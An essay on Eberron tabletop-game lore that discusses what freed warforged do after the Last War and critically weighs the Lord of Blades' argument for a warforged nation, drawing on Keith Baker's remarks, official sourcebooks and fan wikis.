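
A warforged in 998 YK has been free for two years, and before that other people always decided its purpose. According to Game of Tomes, many warforged now look for another concrete task, such as protecting their friends, completing a contract or exploring a country, and commit to it as fully as they once did to war. The Forgotten Realms Wiki, an encyclopedia written by players, adds that they tend to work hard, dislike failing and enjoy carrying out orders. These habits probably make it easy for a warforged to keep a job, but they are less help in choosing one, and they make the warforged easy to exploit.

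### A body with a job built in

A warforged can't simply leave war behind, because its body was built for it. In *Keith Baker (creator of Eberron) Q & A thread*, an early discussion on the EN World forum, Baker explained that under the 2004 rules an adamantine warforged has a heavier design throughout, with fewer vital spots, rather than a layer of metal over an ordinary body. Nobody can pry off the plates and sell them, and the warforged can't exchange its body for another later. When a player reported that the plating made climbing very hard, Baker told him to imagine the warforged swimming. He also said that in his own games the warforged always took the night watch, since everyone else needed to sleep.

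Baker's artificer Smith became an inventor like his own makers, but his adamantine plating still put him in the front line. Baker saw the plating as more than a burden. When he revived Smith for a charity game in 2014, the newer rules had no equivalent, and he complained that the character wouldn't be the same without the plating.

Rose, another of Baker's characters, is a druid, a spellcaster who draws on nature. The plants that grow from her root-like muscles are usually roses, but she can grow whatever herb she needs. In the rules, this is a herbalism kit built into her body, and it does no more than an ordinary one. Baker likes the idea of a warforged designed for one purpose with the right tool built in, though he meant such models to be rare prototypes. The 2019 book left out built-in tools, so he brought them back in *Exploring Eberron*, his own unofficial supplement.

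If Rose's makers gave her the kit, they presumably wanted a healer, and people still need healers in peacetime. She could keep her trade, while Smith had to find a new one. Other warforged do things that no designer could have planned for. In *Dragonmarks*, Baker recalls a warforged paladin in one of his campaigns who gave another character a book of her own poems, *Rust & Blood*, during a gift exchange. Nobody else at the table had known she was writing poetry.

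The older books also let a warforged change what it was through prestige classes, which are specialised careers for characters with some experience. The juggernaut, in the 2004 book, is an aloof warrior who gradually becomes more like a golem. The reforged, in *Races of Eberron*, seeks out company and becomes more like a creature of flesh. *Secrets of Xen'drik* added a druid who coaxes its wooden parts into growing. These careers let a warforged leave the position halfway between golem and living creature that the 2004 rules gave it. The juggernaut would suit a warforged who thinks House Cannith was right to discourage feelings, and the 2004 book makes the Lord of Blades a juggernaut.

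### Comrades, countries and gods

When a reader asked what culture the warforged have, Baker replied that they are still creating it. He thinks a culture could begin anywhere that many of them live, such as the Cogs, the industrial district beneath Sharn. In a city, warforged can find work and the company of other warforged, though their employers don't always treat them decently.

A warforged who goes home with a human comrade has someone who already values it. But it may be the only warforged for miles, and it will probably outlive its friend, since warforged have shown no signs of ageing. Baker often starts a campaign by making all the heroes veterans of the same unit, which gives a warforged character companions from the first session.

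Others stay loyal to the nation that bought them. Baker describes warforged who cling to that loyalty and to military discipline because nothing else has ever given their lives meaning. Such a warforged could be very hostile to a warforged from an enemy nation. Baker wonders whether it would hate a human soldier from that enemy's army just as much, or would hate the warforged more because it still thinks of warforged as weapons. If it does think of warforged that way, the same view applies to itself.

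The Godforged have taken on a much larger task: building a giant body for the Becoming God. They are wandering monks who believe that every warforged soul is a fragment of this god. A few humans and others have joined them, and replace parts of their flesh with golem or warforged components. In *Exploring Eberron*, quoted in Kanka's *Blades*, Baker says that followers of the Becoming God want to live peacefully with other peoples. The project suits beings who like a clear goal, and it lets warforged, who were themselves manufactured, build something of their own. Their belief also gives them a reason to value warforged from every nation, since all carry part of the same god.

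### The Lord of Blades' argument

The Lord of Blades appeared after the Mourning and is trying to found a warforged nation in the Mournland. Kanka's *The Lord of Blades* reprints his entries from four official books, and his message changes between them. In the 2004 *Eberron Campaign Setting* he preaches supremacy, saying the warforged "were made to rule Eberron" and will "inherit the world by blade and blood". In the 2019 book he begins with a grievance, telling his followers "We were made as weapons" and urging them to be weapons now, so that the nations reap what they have sown.

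Only the later version gives an outsider any reason to agree with him. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The peoples of flesh made the warforged to serve them.
2. As long as those peoples dominate Khorvaire, they may force the warforged back into service.
3. The warforged therefore need a power of their own.
4. That power will be safe only when it has ended human dominance, by destroying or enslaving the nations of flesh.

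Canon almost fully supports the first step. The 2019 book describes the wartime warforged as disposable soldiers and nearly slaves. The main exception is Aarren, but according to Kanka, House Cannith formally disinherited him in 970 YK, so his example is stronger evidence against the house than for it.

There is also plenty of evidence for the second step. Thrane and Karrnath still use indentured warforged, and the 2019 book criticizes the nations for arguing about warforged rights after the war without giving the warforged any say. A player-made guide on LegendKeeper adds that the treaty gave them freedom but no land, resources or reparations. The Lord of Blades goes too far if he claims that people of flesh will *always* be a threat. Two years is a short time to judge from, and Breland sided with the warforged on the question of souls and lets them practise law. In remarks reproduced on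 Kanka, Baker even says that he supports "King Bulwark in 1001 YK", which would put a warforged on the Brelish throne. But even a modest risk of being enslaved again is a good enough reason for a warforged to want protection.

The treaty is too hard to enforce to provide much protection, so the third step is reasonable. The Mournland is a sensible place to try it because the warforged are among the few beings who can thrive there. A state there would not have to drive anyone out, but it would occupy the homeland of the Cyran refugees. The warforged that Cyre bought could argue that they are Cyrans too, so the two groups might have to share the land or divide it.

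The first three steps don't require conquest. A warforged state would need to be strong enough to deter an attack, which takes much less strength than ruling Khorvaire. The Lord of Blades also can't easily condemn the nations for enslaving people and then propose to enslave their people. The threat to the warforged comes from particular governments, nobles and manufacturers, but one villain suggested in the 2019 book is a warforged druid who spreads diseases among the general population.

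The warforged can't replace their dead, so a small warforged state would become weaker each year while its neighbours recovered from the war. The Lord of Blades could argue that the warforged are therefore running out of time, but another war would make this serious problem worse. According to *Five Nations*, many people believe he has stayed in the Mournland because his army is still too small. If he attacked anyway, he would lose followers he can't replace and give the nations a reason to reconsider letting the warforged live.

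A working creation forge would change this calculation. *Five Nations* repeats a rumour that the Lord of Blades is looking for one, but he doesn't seem able to produce new warforged regularly. Kanka retells other tales in which he has already salvaged a forge in the Mournland, and Aarren has gone mad and entered his service. The books leave each Dungeon Master to decide what is true. If he used a forge to build an army, he would be making people to send them to war, as Merrix did.

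Some of his violence doesn't depend on the fourth step. In *Five Nations*, his agents attack outposts in Karrnath and Thrane to free warforged slaves. In the 2019 book, they destroy Cannith workshops and kill nobles known for abusing warforged. Someone who rejects his plans for Khorvaire could still defend the raids that free forced labourers. The assassinations are harder to defend, and the use of plague can't be defended.

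### Life among the Blades

The Lord of Blades' followers call themselves the Blades, and many take names like Saber, Falchion and Scimitar. They memorise his sermons, and the Eberron Wiki describes days structured by drills and recitations. This routine must feel familiar to a veteran who misses having orders. The Blades also believe that he can repair them if they fall and raise them for the final battle, which makes dying for him less frightening.

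The Lord of Blades' followers also have an unusually simple answer to the Question of Souls. According to the official book *Faiths of Eberron*, they don't waste time on it, because "they have awareness and free will, which is enough". The negotiators at Thronehold freed the warforged on the same grounds. A warforged who has spent two years hearing people call it soulless might find this answer more attractive than preaching about conquest.

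But the Lord of Blades allows his followers very little free will. In *Five Nations*, warforged who join him must accept his rule or be destroyed. In *Faiths of Eberron*, they can leave only by dying, and they reject emotion and empathy as weaknesses of their living side. He is finishing the training that House Cannith began. A warforged in his camp has escaped human rule but has less freedom to choose its own life than Smith or Rose.

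The sources differ on how brutal the Blades are. *Faiths of Eberron* describes most of them as fanatics who kill other peoples without remorse. In *Exploring Eberron*, few are bloodthirsty or cruel. They are veterans who choose strategic targets and plan their attacks, and Baker allows that one who had to travel with people of flesh might decide that coexistence is possible. People can respond to a real injustice without all being mad, so his Blades, though unofficial, fit the 2019 book better than the fanatics in *Faiths of Eberron* do.

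According to *Five Nations*, the vast majority of warforged consider the Lord of Blades a false prophet or even an abomination. The 2019 book puts his followers at a small fraction of the warforged who fought in the war, though he has agents in every city with a significant warforged population.

### Who is he?

Nobody in the setting knows who the Lord of Blades is, and even House Phiarlan, whose business is spying, has learned very little about him. In some stories he commanded Cyre's warforged armies. In others he is the last warforged to leave the forges, the missing hero Bulwark, or the person who caused the Mourning.

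The Lord of Blades is mysterious partly because the designers shortened his entry in the 2004 book to save space. Baker recalls that the draft had several sets of game statistics for the character, so that he could grow more powerful along with the heroes. The printed entry kept only a brief note of his lawful evil alignment (the game's label for a character's morals) and his training as a fighter, artificer and juggernaut. Baker thinks the cut was for the best, since it left Dungeon Masters free to take the character in different directions.

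Baker had also planned a large part for the Lord of Blades in the *Dreaming Dark* novels. Wizards of the Coast didn't want him to appear in fiction that early in the setting's life, so Baker used another character, Harmattan, instead. The novels aren't canon, but readers would have found a portrait by the setting's creator hard to forget.

In the one session where Baker used the Lord of Blades, he turned out to be an identity that a group of warforged had invented at the end of the war and shared. The heroes could defeat one Lord of Blades and then discover that he had been active somewhere else at the same time. Baker compares this to learning that the comic-book villain Doctor Doom had only ever been a group of his robot doubles.

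The Lord of Blades' identity affects how far anyone should trust his argument. If he is Bulwark, the warforged who did most to win the treaty has concluded that the treaty wasn't enough. The 2019 book also mentions a theory that Aarren moved his own mind into a warforged body, and Baker has suggested that Aarren might just be wearing warforged armour. In either case, a human would be leading the revolt against human rule. Baker also allows that the Lord of Blades could be a disguised fiend. In that case, his followers would be risking their lives for someone who didn't care about them, though their complaints would still be true.

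### A grievance in a villain's mouth

Players usually meet the Lord of Blades as an enemy and risk dismissing his grievance along with him. Canon makes this easier because Bulwark, the best-known warforged who worked within the law, has disappeared, while the Lord of Blades preaches slaughter and is recruiting all over Khorvaire.

The 2019 book tries to prevent this by telling Dungeon Masters that the Lord of Blades's appeal is "grounded in legitimate grievances, even if the proposed action is abhorrent". In one suggested adventure, the heroes drive off a warforged attack on a foundry in Sharn and then realise that its owners are mistreating their warforged workers. In another, a bard who supports the Lord of Blades but takes no part in the violence travels among groups of warforged, describing the abuses they suffer. These suggestions work because the warforged still have a grievance after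 the heroes have won the fight, or when there is nobody to fight. A Dungeon Master who uses only the raids will leave out most of that grievance.

In *Eberron Flashback*, Baker offers a more general defence. He isn't discussing the warforged, but he argues that alignment describes how people pursue their goals, not whether their cause is just. For example, one good ruler in Eberron wants to restart the Last War, and one evil ruler wants peace. On this view, calling the Lord of Blades evil doesn't count against his wish to give the warforged a future. The argument does less to defend his wish to enslave everyone else, because that is a goal as well as a method.

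In Sly Flourish's *Villains*, a set of campaign notes, the Lord of Blades leads one of several factions chasing a powerful weapon, which he wants in order to free the warforged forever. At least one player has proposed a campaign in which the heroes are warforged who help him build a city of their own. Players probably often have to decide whether to side with him, because warforged are popular characters. Manuel (2026), in *Reading Club*, captioned the cover image for a podcast episode on Eberron from the games outlet Rascal with "Everybody wants to play the robot".

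In the follow-up episode, *Talkback* (2026), Manuel quotes a listener called Darrin, who ran a campaign in which every hero was a warforged trying to learn where their souls came from. They found the illegal creation forge in Sharn where the younger Merrix was still making warforged, and they made a deal with him. He took them deep into Xen'drik, where they raced the Lord of Blades' servants to the ruins in which House Cannith had rediscovered how to build creation forges. Those servants were also warforged, but they wanted to stop Merrix from making more.
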